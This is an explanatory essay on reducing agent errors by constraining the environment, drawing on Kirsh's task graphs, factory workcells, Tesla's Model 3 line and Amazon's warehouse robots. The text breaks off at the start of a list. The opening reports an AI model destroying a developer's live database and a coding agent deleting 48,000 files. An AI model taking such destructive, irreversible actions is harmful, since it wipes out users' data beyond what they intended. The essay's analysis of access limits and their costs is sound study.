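# Simplifying the environment instead of the agent to reduce decision errors

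## Two ways to reduce an agent's errors

People responsible for an agent that makes serious mistakes can make it better at choosing, or they can change its environment so that fewer wrong choices are available or wrong choices do less damage. Factories, stock exchanges and software companies face this decision. Much of the theory comes from cognitive science and artificial intelligence research of the 1990s, with examples taken from animals, kitchens and supermarket checkouts.

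A recent accident shows the choice in practice. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's AI model, had confused a developer's live system with the test system and destroyed the database. Backups recovered only part of the data, and Antipov called the episode a lesson in the consequences of unrestricted access rights.

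The developer could now look for a more careful agent, such as a stronger model or the same model trained to check which system it is connected to before it deletes anything. If that works, it prevents this mistake and probably some others like it. Alternatively, the developer could give the agent a password that opens only the test database. The agent would confuse the two systems as often as before, but it couldn't reach the live data, even when the developer wanted it to change that data.

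### Agents, competence and coverage

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions towards a goal, such as a robot, a trader, a trading program or an AI model with tools. Its *task environment* consists of the states it can encounter, the actions open to it in each state, and the consequences of those actions. Its *action space* is the set of actions it can take at a given moment. *Simplifying the environment* means changing the states, actions or consequences so that fewer errors are possible or errors do less harm.

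*Competence* is how reliably an agent chooses well in an environment that nobody has simplified for it. The test-only password therefore doesn't make the agent more competent, even if it ends the accidents. It also reduces *coverage*, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent can still do after the simplification. Users notice lost coverage as *false refusals*, legitimate actions that a constraint blocks.

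An *AI agent* today is usually a language model running in a loop. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, requests an action, receives the result, and repeats this until the task is over. Each request, known as a *tool call*, is a short piece of structured text that names a function, such as "run this command" or "send this payment", and supplies the details. Ordinary software then carries it out. An engineer can shrink the agent's action space by changing which calls that software accepts, without altering the model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score depends on both the agent and its tools, so a change to either can improve it.

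### Simon's ant

Separating the agent's contribution to behavior from the environment's is an old problem. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon described an ant crossing a beach. The ant climbs small dunes at an angle and goes around pebbles, and its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon hypothesized that the ant is quite simple and that most of the complexity in its path comes from the beach. He proposed the same hypothesis for human thinking and insisted that evidence could overturn it.

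If Simon was right, smoothing the beach will make the ant walk straighter. But an observer can then infer little about the ant's skill from its path, because good and poor navigators leave similar tracks on smooth sand. Gray, Neth and Schoelles (2006), in *The Functional Task Environment*, read the parable as a warning against mistaking limits imposed by the environment for limits of human thought. It is just as easy to credit an agent with strengths that come from its environment, so a year without accidents in a simplified environment is weak evidence of competence.

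The border between agent and environment is not always clear. Simon counted a person's stored memories as part of the environment to which the person adapts. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) complained that Simon's work with Allen Newell often left unclear whether problem solving happens inside the head or through dealings with the physical world. In practice, one can ask whether a change would remain if the agent were replaced. If another model took over the job, the test-only password would still protect the live database, but the old model's extra training would be lost.

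### Kirsh's account of a task

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996), gave the idea of changing the environment a formal shape. He represented a task as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The points are states in which the agent has to choose, the arrows are actions, and an attempt at the task is a path from a starting state towards one of the states that count as success. A full description needs six things:

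- a starting state;
- a goal condition, which settles whether the agent has succeeded;
- a set of choice points;
- a finite set of actions available at each choice point;
- a consequence function, which gives the new state that each action produces;
- a metric, which gives the cost of getting from one state to the next in steps, energy, time or reliability.

Kirsh then separated actions inside the task, which move the agent along the graph's arrows, from actions outside it, which change the graph itself. After such a change, the agent follows its old habits on the new graph. He described several ways to change the graph.

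The simplest method is to avoid hard starting states, which Kirsh called "Just Say No". A beaver that meets an awkward stream looks for another one. Novice chess players mostly play other novices, so they rarely reach the positions that an expert would force on them. In both examples, the agent's skill stays the same, but its average and worst results improve because it no longer faces the difficult situations. A related method, routine maintenance, stops bad states from arising. Squirrels clear rotting vegetation out of their burrows and store nuts before the snow buries them.

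A second group of changes concerns the actions themselves. Kirsh's main example was tool use, which often makes the graph larger. New Caledonian crows bite twigs into hooks and cut probes from stiff leaves to reach otherwise inaccessible insects. A tray lets a person carry several objects in one trip, so one action replaces many. Tools also add choices. For example, a chimpanzee with a stone hammer can now usefully sort nuts into those that crack without the hammer, those that need it and those that never crack. A redesign can therefore add options and still make a task easier, if the new actions shorten the path more than the new choices complicate it.

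Kirsh also listed changes to the consequence function. In his example, a lion about to attack a herd can first climb a hill to see how the animals are spread out. He values an attack at 4.5 on average without this information and 5 with it, so the climb is worthwhile if it reduces the value of the hunt by less than 0.5. But the climb changes what the lion knows about the consequences, and one could as easily say that the lion has become better at choosing. Kirsh anticipated this objection and replied that if scouting counts as part of hunting, there is no natural place to stop, and every stroll that teaches a lion about the terrain becomes hunting too. That is a reason to draw a line somewhere, but it doesn't quite show that scouting changes the environment. The test database is a clearer example, because the agent issues the same delete command but now destroys something replaceable.

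The last method makes the graph easier to think about without changing it. Kirsh called this improving a task's "cognitive congeniality" and illustrated it with the game of 15. Two players take turns picking numbered cards, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the players lay the cards out as a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses. The legal moves and winning positions correspond exactly, but the players can now see which cards add up to 15 instead of having to calculate it.

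There is some experimental evidence for this kind of gain. In *Complementary Strategies*, Kirsh had five people add up the value of coins in pictures. When they had to keep their hands still, they gave the wrong total 68% of the time and took 22.5 seconds on average. When they could point and count on their fingers, they were wrong 42% of the time and took 18.7 seconds. His 1996 paper gives lower error rates for counting 30 coins: over 50% without hands, about 35% with pointing, and about 20% when people could move the coins. Five people is a very small sample and the two sets of figures don't match, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both show fewer errors when people could use their hands.

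Pointing at a coin helps someone who is already trying to count, but it doesn't make any error impossible. *The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) distinguishes two kinds of *jig*, a workshop term for a device that holds an object so that it can move in fewer ways. A physical jig, such as a wedge under a door, removes possible actions. An informational jig, such as a rag that an engineer leaves on a hot pipe, leaves the actions possible but keeps the agent from considering them. Similarly, an agent can dismiss a warning but cannot override a *hard limit*. A warning works only if the agent notices it and responds sensibly. A hard limit works regardless of the agent's competence, so it blocks legitimate exceptions along with errors.

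### Regularities that someone has to maintain

Kirsh's idea of maintenance draws considerably on earlier work on planning. Planning researchers had mostly assumed that an agent learns by finding regularities in the world and exploiting them. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) pointed out that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can also create regularities and maintain them. A cook who always returns the knives to the same drawer can follow a plan that has no step for finding a knife. The cook has less to learn, and the plan has fewer steps that can fail.

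The factory *workcell*, a station built around a robot so that parts, tools and people are always in the positions the robot is programmed for, applies this on an industrial scale. Agre and Horswill used the example of a hospital, which keeps some rooms more sterile than others, sterilises instruments after every use, and treats anything in a paper wrapper as clean and anything in the bin as dirty. Staff can then make the right choice without having to detect germs. They could in principle monitor every patient constantly, judge how far each infection had got and treat it once it became severe, but that would demand very good judgement all the time.

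Keeping an environment simple takes regular work, even on days when nobody needs the simplification, because the order it depends on decays without upkeep. Agre and Horswill noted that a hospital that happened to have no patients would still disinfect its bathrooms. Simplification may also have drawbacks for learning. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already argued that an agent that imposes as much stability as it can must accept trade-offs in how it learns and plans.

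### What a redesign can cost

Kirsh cautioned that an improvement to one task may be a loss overall, because a creature lives in many overlapping task environments at once. A chimpanzee that leaves a good nut-cracking stone where it will next be useful saves itself a search, but the stone may also reveal the animal's presence to predators. He therefore considered a redesign worthwhile if it raised the return in at least one task without lowering it in any other, or if the gain more than made up for the losses elsewhere. Applying this standard requires looking beyond the task that was simplified.

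An agent that avoids hard cases often gives up the largest rewards. Kirsh's example is a low-ranking male animal that backs away from every fight with a dominant one. This is sensible, because he would probably lose and might be badly hurt, but it also means that he will never have access to several females. Kirsh also assumed that the creature had finished learning. An agent that is still improving may need some of the hard cases as practice.

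Restricting an agent's actions also limits its ability to improvise, and this loss is hard to measure beforehand. People improvise when they run into trouble, and Agre and Horswill mention prying open a lid with the handle of a spoon. A list of permitted actions tends to include the customary ones and omit improvised ones like this. A payment agent that can send money only to approved recipients can't pay a plumber in an emergency unless someone has already added the plumber to the list.

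### A worked example

To illustrate how these gains and losses trade off with invented numbers, suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes the task with probability 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%.

Now suppose a simplified environment cuts the error rate to 0.1% per step but excludes 10% of tasks. The agent completes 0.999²⁰ = 98.0% of the tasks it attempts. Across all tasks, including those it has to refuse, it completes 0.9 × 98.0% = 88.2%, which makes the simplification better by more than six percentage points.

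This advantage is fairly easy to lose, however. An agent without the simplification also completes 88.2% of tasks when (1 − *e*)²⁰ = 0.882, where *e* is its error rate per step, or about 0.62%. Improving the agent therefore overtakes simplifying the environment once it removes about two fifths of the errors, even though the simplification removes nine tenths. This is because the simplified environment excludes 10% of tasks, so the agent can't complete more than 90% however safe the environment becomes. A constraint doesn't have to be especially clumsy to exclude that many. If it wrongly blocks one legitimate action in 190, and the agent has no way around the block, about 10% of 20-step tasks will hit a false refusal.

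So far we have counted a failed task the same as a refused one, which is often wrong. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a failure involving junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. The deletion allegedly took less than two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. If the agent had refused to tidy those folders, the developer would have lost very little.

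Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −5, and a refused task 0. If *p* is the chance of success on an attempted task, the average value of an attempt is *p* − 5(1 − *p*). For the simplified environment, the average value per task is this amount times the coverage, 0.9.

| Environment | Error rate per step | Share of all tasks completed | Value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1% | 81.8% | −0.09 |
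| Open | 0.62% | 88.3% | 0.30 |
| Open | 0.2% | 96.1% | 0.76 |
| Open | 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.88 |
| Simplified, 90% coverage | 0.1% | 88.2% | 0.79 |

At an error rate of 0.2%, the agent completes 96.1% of tasks in the open environment and 88.2% in the simplified one, but the open environment is still the worse choice because its value per task is 0.76, compared with 0.79. The original agent, with an error rate of 1%, does slightly more harm than good and would be better switched off. The open environment is now the better choice only when the error rate is below about 0.18%, down from 0.62%.

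In general, suppose a failure does *k* times as much harm as a success does good, coverage is *c*, and an attempted task in the simplified environment succeeds with probability *p*ₛ. The open environment is better when its own probability of success exceeds *c* × *p*ₛ + (1 − *c*) × *k* / (1 + *k*). When *k* is very large, the better environment is the one that produces fewer failures in total, so the open agent in the example would need an error rate below about 0.09%.

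The answer also depends on how much harm a refusal does, such as losing a customer or making a person do the work by hand. If the harm from each refused task is more than about 0.29 of the value of a success, the open environment is again the better choice at the 0.2% error rate.

The comparison understates the benefit of simplification a little, because it holds the error rate in the simplified environment at 0.1% while the agent improves. A better agent would presumably make fewer mistakes there too. If simplification always removed nine tenths of the errors, the open environment would do better only once the agent's error rate in it fell below about 0.09%, with failures still costing 5. A designer can also use both approaches, and when failures are expensive, the combination can outperform a better agent alone for a long time.

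The model leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the simplification, which can determine which approach is better. At the 0.2% error rate, simplifying the environment gains less than 0.03 of the value of a success per task. If the simplification costs as much as 1,000 successes are worth, it needs about 35,000 tasks to pay for itself, compared with about 1,100 for the original agent with a 1% error rate. Improving an agent also costs money, but a developer who buys a better model shares that cost with the model's other customers.

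Real errors also don't follow the model exactly. Agents sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so long tasks are safer than the multiplication suggests. Some errors come in clusters. If the list of approved recipients contains a wrong account, for example, every payment to that entry fails in the same way. The excluded tenth of tasks is also unlikely to be a random tenth. If it contains mostly tasks that the agent would have gotten wrong, excluding it loses almost nothing, but if it contains the most valuable work, the 90% figure overstates how much of the work's value the agent still covers.

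The 0.1% error rate holds only as long as the environment stays the way its designers left it. Horswill observed in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* that when designers specialise an agent to an environment, it can be unclear which of its properties the agent depends on, or how. A change that looks harmless may therefore remove a property the agent depends on.

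## Factory robots and the workcells built around them

A conventional industrial robot can repeat a movement very precisely, but it has almost no ability to judge what is in front of it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) ranks robot control methods on five levels, the lowest of which consists of fixed trajectories and simple triggers with no adaptation. Engineers make such a robot useful by building a workcell that leaves it very little to judge.

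Suppose a robot has to press plastic caps onto metal housings. In an unprepared room it would have to find a cap in a bin, work out which way up it is, choose a grip, find the housing, work out its angle, and make sure that nobody is in the way. A workcell removes these decisions. A feeder lines up the caps, all the same way up, and the front cap always stops at the same point. A *fixture*, a clamp or a nest cut to the shape of the part, holds each housing in the same place at the same angle. An engineer can then record both positions in the robot's program. The robot waits until simple sensors detect that a cap has arrived and that the clamp has closed. A fence surrounds the cell, and an *interlock*, a switch on the gate, stops the robot when somebody opens the gate.

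The robot can no longer fit a cap upside down, because no upside-down caps reach it. It can still drop a cap, and it will fit cracked caps unless someone adds a check for cracks.

### The bowl feeder

The oldest and still most common way to get parts the same way up is the vibratory bowl feeder, according to Berretty, Goldberg and colleagues in *Trap Design for Vibratory Bowl Feeders*. Parts lie in a heap at the bottom of a bowl, which vibrates with a twisting motion that makes them climb a spiral track around its wall. The track tilts slightly towards a railing, so each part settles against the railing in one of a few stable orientations. Further up, the parts meet blades, grooves and *traps* (gaps cut into the track). Parts in the wrong orientation fall back into the bowl and climb the track again.

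Berretty and colleagues treat a part as safe from falling while its center of mass lies inside the convex hull of the area that the track still supports, which is the shape a rubber band would make around that area. When a gap is cut straight across the track, a part gets over if its front edge reaches the far side before its center of mass leaves the near side, so the gap must be shorter than half the part's length along the track. A flat part measuring 30 by 20 mm survives any gap under 15 mm if it travels lengthwise, but only gaps under 10 mm if it travels crosswise. A 12 mm gap therefore lets lengthwise parts through and drops crosswise ones.

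Bowl feeders tolerate errors unusually well because dropping a part wastes only a little time, but changing the part's shape is expensive because it requires a new track. Goldberg, in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, wrote that redesigning a feeder by trial and error can take several months, that an untested orientation may jam the track, and that an effective track may not exist for every part. Berretty and colleagues later gave algorithms that design some kinds of trap from the part's geometry, and successfully tested several of these traps. But industry seems to have been slow to change its methods. Haraldson, Sørensen and Mathiesen, in *Free-form Trap Design for Vibratory Feeders*, found that designers still rely largely on experience and trial and error.

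### Orienting a part without looking at it

A bowl feeder rejects parts that are in the wrong orientation. A robot can instead turn every part to the right orientation without sensing how it lies. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, dropped a flat object into a tray and had a robot tilt the tray. The object slides into walls and corners, and some tilts bring two different starting orientations to the same final one. For some objects, a sequence of tilts leaves only one possible orientation. LaValle (2020), in *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, gives the example of an L-shaped Allen wrench, which ends up in the same orientation however it started.

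Erdmann and Mason described this as performing conditional actions mechanically instead of gathering information from the environment. A robot with a camera needs a rule such as "if the wrench points left, turn it". Here the tray wall turns the wrench only if it points left, so the robot performs the same tilts in both cases.

*Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences* (Mannam, Volkov and colleagues, 2018) examines when tilting a tray can bring a part to a known position without sensors. In simulation, the researchers tried 43 random sequences of 50 tilts on an Allen wrench, each from 10,000 starting positions. In 29 of the sequences, every starting position led to the same final position, at the coarse resolution they used. The best sequence needed eight tilts, against five for Erdmann and Mason's planned one, so planning saves time but isn't always essential. Uniform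 friction matters more than planning. The eight-tilt sequence worked on 10 of 13 trays with slightly uneven friction, but never worked fully on seven trays with more uneven friction, even when extended to 50 tilts. In physical tests, the metal wrench also wore down the metal tray and changed its friction, so the method gradually degrades the uniform friction it depends on.

Goldberg replaced the tray with a gripper that has two parallel jaws, and proved that a plan made up of *squeezes* exists for any flat part whose outline, after filling in any hollows, is a polygon. In each squeeze, the gripper turns to a chosen angle, closes its jaws as far as they will go, and opens them again. Goldberg assumed that the jaws are frictionless and touch the part at the same moment.

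The 30 by 20 mm rectangle from earlier lies between the jaws, with its long sides at an unknown angle θ to them. For θ from 0° to 90°, the jaws touch the part when they are 30 sin θ + 20 cos θ millimeters apart, and the distances from 90° to 180° mirror these. Closing the jaws can only reduce this distance, so the part rotates until the distance reaches a minimum. The minima are 20 mm, with the long sides against the jaws, and 30 mm, with the short sides against them. Between them, the distance peaks where tan θ = 30/20, at about 56.3°.

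After a squeeze at 0°, a part whose long sides started less than 56.3° from the jaws, in either direction, lies with those sides against them. Any other part ends up at right angles to the jaws. The squeeze therefore reduces an unlimited number of possible orientations to two. The gripper then turns by 45° and squeezes again. Both remaining orientations are 45° from the new jaw direction, which is less than 56.3°, so in either case the part turns until its long sides lie against the jaws.

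| Long sides at the start | After the squeeze at 0° | Angle to the jaws before the next squeeze | After the squeeze at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0° | 45° | 45° |
| 50° | 0° | 45° | 45° |
| 70° | 90° | 45° | 45° |
| 110° | 90° | 45° | 45° |
| 150° | 0° | 45° | 45° |

The part may also have turned by 180°, but a rectangle looks the same after that turn, so its orientation is known "up to symmetry". The second squeeze would work at any angle between 33.7° and 56.3°, which allows an error of up to 11.3° on either side of 45°. A nearly square part of 21 by 20 mm would allow only 1.4°.

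For more complicated shapes, Goldberg's algorithm works backward. It finds the widest range of starting angles that one squeeze reduces to a single angle. It then finds a wider range that a squeeze can shrink to fit inside the previous one, and repeats this until the range covers every orientation that symmetry allows it to distinguish. The running time for a part with *n* sides grows in proportion to *n*² log *n*, and the program took well under a second on each of hundreds of shapes. Squeezing alone can't distinguish an irregular part from the same part turned 180°, because the gripper is symmetrical. Pushing the part with one jaw before closing the other removes this ambiguity. An irregular four-sided part needed four such push-and-squeeze actions.

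The push-and-squeeze plans worked in almost all trials when Goldberg tested them on robots at two universities. The failures probably came from pushing too short a distance or from errors in the estimated center of mass. The method works only for flat parts that arrive one at a time, and it is slower than a bowl feeder unless the factory lines up several grippers, one for each squeeze. But a new part needs a new program instead of a new piece of metal, which removes much of the changeover cost.

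### Keeping people out

People are harder to put in a known position than parts, so most workcells exclude them. For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed nine European robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes. They described the cage as the traditional solution, which stops anyone from entering while the robot is running but takes up extra floor space. Because the cage keeps people out, the robot inside doesn't need to detect them.

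Since about the 2010s, robot makers have also sold lighter "collaborative" arms that limit their own force or stop on contact. One large manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that "collaborative robotics is slow-motion robotics". Another used almost only collaborative arms but kept them all behind Plexiglass because the parts they handled had sharp edges. Collaborative arms made up about 3% of the industrial robots installed in 2018, according to International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figures in Robotics & Automation News' *IFR report*.

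The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the current international safety standard for industrial robots, requires whoever builds the cell to assess and reduce the risks of the whole application, including the tool and the parts. It does not require a fence around every robot. One option is a fixed guard with interlocked gates. Another is a light curtain or scanner, placed far enough away that the robot stops before a person can reach it. The standard also permits people to share the robot's space if it keeps a monitored distance from them, or if any contact stays below set limits on force and pressure.

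The standard allows a factory to replace the fence with better sensing, but the factory often has to leave more space around the robot or run it more slowly. Safety engineers usually assume that a person approaches at 1.6 meters per second. If the system needs half a second to detect the person and stop the robot, the person covers 0.8 meters in that time, and the designer still has to add distance for the robot's own movement and the sensor's error. A slower robot needs less room but does less work.

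### What the simplification costs

IFR estimated the 2018 market at $16.5 billion for robots alone and about $50 billion with software, peripherals and systems engineering included, so everything around the robots cost about twice as much as the robots. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) reports that integration sometimes costs four to five times as much as the hardware. The IFR figure is an average over the whole market, so the two are compatible if small or unusual installations cost much more than large ones.

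Integration can also take several months, and the site may change in the meantime. In one project described in *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration*, engineers designed the system and then found that a pole now blocked the robot's path.

A consumer-goods manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that companies often have to redesign a workcell completely around new grippers when they introduce a new object. The manufacturer saw no sense in automating unless it planned to make a large number of items. Robots had become cheap enough that many firms scrapped them with the old production line, which suggests that much of a workcell's value lies in its fit to one product.

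Adding a camera didn't solve the problem at the time. The same manufacturer had installed a vision system that broke down after small changes to the parts, and said slight changes in lighting could have the same effect. A carmaker in the study expected a robot to run around the clock for at least seven years. Under that requirement, a reliable robot that tolerates no variation can be worth more than one that tolerates variation but occasionally fails.

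### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla tried to automate a car factory to an unusual degree and had to scale back. It began building the Model 3 in July 2017 and aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year, but it made 2,425 in all of the fourth quarter. It first reached 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018.

Tesla's worst bottleneck in 2017 was the automated line for battery modules in Nevada, where it brought in people to do some of the work by hand while engineers reworked the machines and their software. At its car plant in Fremont, California, it removed a complicated network of conveyors that carried parts to the assembly line. In April 2018 Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", called it his own mistake, and added that "humans are underrated". In May the company told shareholders that it had temporarily cut back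 automation and introduced semi-automated and manual work. In June it added an assembly line with far less automation in a large tent.

Musk's most detailed example, from a call with investors, was a robot that laid fiberglass mats on top of battery packs. The robot used a vision system and often misplaced the mats or failed to pick them up. Tesla then compared cars with and without the mats, found no difference in cabin noise, and stopped using them.

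The robot couldn't do a job that human hands could. A workcell is meant to make up for that lack of competence, but it can't with a soft mat, because no feeder or fixture can give the mat a fixed shape. The manufacturers that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble. One said that grippers struggled with flexible objects, and the carmaker among them had automated less of its final assembly because that work needed more flexibility. Tesla had put robots into a part of the factory that its competitors had largely left to people.

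Haste made things worse. Reuters reported in April 2017 that Tesla planned to skip the usual trial with cheap temporary tooling and order its permanent equipment straight away. A trial would probably have exposed the mat robot's problems before a production line depended on it, but it wouldn't have made the robot better at handling mats. Haste is a more convincing explanation for the battery module problems. Tesla later brought in a new automated module line from its German engineering subsidiary, so it evidently still thought robots could do this work. The public accounts come mostly from Tesla and don't include failure rates for individual stations, so it is hard to say how many months of delay each cause explains.

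### Robots that learn the task

Robots in 2026 can do some of what Tesla's couldn't. Many run a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers train it first on large amounts of varied data and then on examples of the particular job.

Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported in March that two humanoid robots in Xiaomi's car factory had loaded self-tapping nuts for three hours with a 90.2% success rate, within the line's 76-second cycle time. By July the rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The success rate was 90% for two new jobs, sorting flexible side panels and folding parts bins. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* noted that the July announcement gave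 no cycle time, so the robots may have gained reliability by slowing down. Xiaomi's president had told an interviewer that keeping pace with the line was the biggest challenge, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*.

The nut station still had much of its workcell. In the March trial, an automated feeder presented the nuts, and the robots placed them in a fixture where the station tightened them automatically. The fixture also caused some of the difficulty, because its magnetic positioning pin could pull a nut out of line.

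Higher reliability is possible on a rigid product. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese robot maker, reported success in more than 99.9% of operations on a tablet production line, at 19 to 20 seconds each. Its robots load tablets into test fixtures with millimeter accuracy and remove them. The system needs no custom tooling and handles several models on the same line. Integrating it into the line took 36 hours, within a project of about four months. One robot handling one tablet per operation could not reach the stated throughput of up to 310 tablets an hour at that pace, so the figure presumably covers several robots or several tablets at a time. Wojciechowska (2026), in *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł*, reported success close to 100% during AGIBOT's six-day broadcast of the same type of robot working in a factory.

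The amount of training a new task needs seems to vary widely. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots on a live electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea, that grasped motors, inserted cables and soldered them after less than 20 minutes of real-world data per task. They worked without a fence, but had to pause for safety and material handling, which lengthened the effective cycle. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports that engineers at a Siemens factory in Erlangen collected 2,535 examples, about 10 hours of data, to adapt one pretrained model to one packaging job, and still saw recurring failures. The robot had to take a transparent bag from a pile and tuck it into a box so that nothing stuck out, a task closer to handling Tesla's mats than a rigid tablet.

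Learning can also make a fixture cheaper by letting it be less exact. In *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026), a robot mounted terminals on a metal rail that the experimenters shifted by up to 5 mm and rotated by up to 8°. Over 1,034 assemblies in three experiments, the robot mostly achieved success rates of up to 100%, and in the first experiment the rates fell only at the largest rotations. These errors in position are much larger than those normally found in industry, so a factory could use a less exact fixture, though it would still need to hold the rail to within a few millimeters.

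Speed and tight tolerances remain difficult. In *LIBERO-Industry*, Sung, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose robot models on tasks with product variants, moving parts, time limits and tight fits, and performance fell as they added and combined these constraints. Kube and colleagues assessed 324 such models against 149 industrial criteria, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A model trained for one station can do much better than these general models, as the tablet line shows.

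Fixtures therefore keep their advantage where a factory makes the same rigid part for years and a stoppage is expensive. A station that runs all day with a 76-second cycle makes about 1,137 attempts, and at 98% success it fails about 23 times. If a worker can correct each failure in a minute without stopping the line, the corrections take less than half an hour a day. If the line has to stop for that minute, the plant loses about 18 cars a day.

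## Amazon's warehouse robots: a fenced floor and learned picking

A factory can give its robots the same part for years, but a single Amazon warehouse may stock more than a million different items. Amazon needs robots to carry shelves across the building and to put items on those shelves and take them off. It simplified the floor so that robots with very little decision-making ability could carry the shelves. It couldn't simplify the stock in the same way, so handling items has required more capable robots.

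By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, most of which move things around, but only a few thousand arms that pick up items or packages, according to Zhong (2026) in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* ("After a million robots, Amazon is still solving the picking problem"). The transport robots had a head start of many years, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two approaches.

### The Kiva floor

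The transport system came from Kiva Systems, which opened its first permanent installation in 2006. Amazon bought the company in 2012. In an ordinary warehouse, workers spend about three quarters of their time walking, according to ASME's *The Proving Grounds*. In a Kiva warehouse, people stay out of the storage area. Low robots drive under shelving units called *pods*, lift them and carry them to workers at the edge of the floor.

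In *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (2008), Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz contrasted this "controlled, known environment" with planetary exploration and search and rescue. They said it greatly simplified the design of how a robot finds its position, plans its route and avoids collisions.

A robot on an unmarked floor can estimate its position by counting the turns of its wheels, but small errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance traveled, it is off by a meter after 100 meters. Kiva's engineers put a square barcode on the floor every 40 inches (about one meter) and gave each robot a camera that points down, according to Robohub's *Meet the drone that already delivers your packages, Kiva robot teardown* (2016). With the same drift, the estimate is off by only about a centimeter when the robot reaches the next barcode and corrects it.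 A second camera points up at the underside of the pod.

The grid also turns the floor into a graph like the ones Kirsh used to describe tasks, with positions as points and moves between neighboring positions as arrows. Kiva's software plans routes with A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest sum of the distance so far and an estimate of the distance left. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route that A* selects is the shortest. On a grid, the estimate can be the number of rows and columns left to cross. A floor of 100 by 100 positions has only 10,000 points with at most four moves from each, which a computer can search quickly.

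The software tracks the robots' positions, so it can prevent most collisions by never sending two robots to the same place at once. It doesn't have to predict what a person will do. As a backup, each robot has infrared sensors and a bumper made of flexible tubing, and it stops if the pressure in the tubing changes.

The grid did little to help decide which robot should bring which pod to which worker. A warehouse can have tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of bins, and customers keep adding orders. Wurman and colleagues considered searching for the best overall plan impractical, so Kiva's software used rules of thumb, such as giving a worker orders that share products and storing popular pods near the stations.

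### What the fence gained and cost

Wurman and colleagues, who all worked for Kiva, reported that workers typically became at least twice as productive. In a trial at a candy warehouse, where the picker had driven around on a forklift, the gain was five- to sixfold. Kiva also simplified the workers' task with lights and laser pointers that showed which bin to reach into. "You almost couldn't make a mistake," Bruce Welty, whose company Quiet Logistics used the system, told ASME. Without people or forklifts in the aisles, operators could fit up to 25% more storage into the same area.

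Welty spent more than $10 million on the system and had to arrange the whole warehouse around it. Staff had to maintain thousands of floor stickers, and when something fell off a pod, somebody had to enter the robots' area to fetch it. The infrared sensors didn't always prevent serious accidents. A fence doesn't protect people who have to cross it, so much of the remaining risk can come from rare visits to make repairs or fetch fallen items.

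Welty had a commercial interest in these complaints, having founded a rival robot company after Amazon kept Kiva's robots for itself. Several such rivals built more capable robots that could drive among people in an ordinary warehouse, so customers didn't have to rebuild theirs. Jerome Dubois, a former Kiva executive who co-founded one of these companies, estimated the cost at $60,000 per packing station, compared with $500,000 for Kiva, but conceded that his robots were less efficient.

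The fenced floor was more adaptable than the conveyors it replaced. When an electrician needed to drive a large lift onto one customer's floor, Kiva's staff blocked off the area in software, and the robots took other routes while workers kept filling orders.

### The picking contests

The bins on a pod are about a foot square and hold up to 10 items on average, according to Amazon. Between 2015 and 2017 the company ran annual contests to see whether robots could handle this kind of clutter. The first drew 26 teams, whose robots had to pick items from a warehouse shelf, as Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) recount in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*.

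The winner of the 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge picked 9 of 12 items. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) notes that the other leading robots placed the collecting box below the shelf and positioned a board as a ramp, so that dropped items would slide into the box. The ramp did not improve their grip, but a dropped item now often counted as a successful pick.

In the 2017 final, the robot that Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017) describe in *Cartman* took 27 minutes to stow 14 of 16 items and pick all 9. That is about 51 items an hour, which is too slow for a working warehouse. The contests also used only tens of different products.

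### How Vulcan stows an item

Amazon announced its Vulcan robots in 2025. One version stows items in real warehouses and another picks them. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing system, which Amazon designed to handle 80% of the items in a warehouse at 300 an hour.

The simplified floor made this job harder. Elastic bands stretch across the front of each bin to stop items falling out while the mobile robots carry the pod. The bands are partly transparent, which interferes with ordinary depth cameras, and something has to pull them aside before an item can go in. Kirsh's warning about overlapping task environments applies here, because the bands protect the stock in transport but obstruct the arm.

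The stowing process has five steps:

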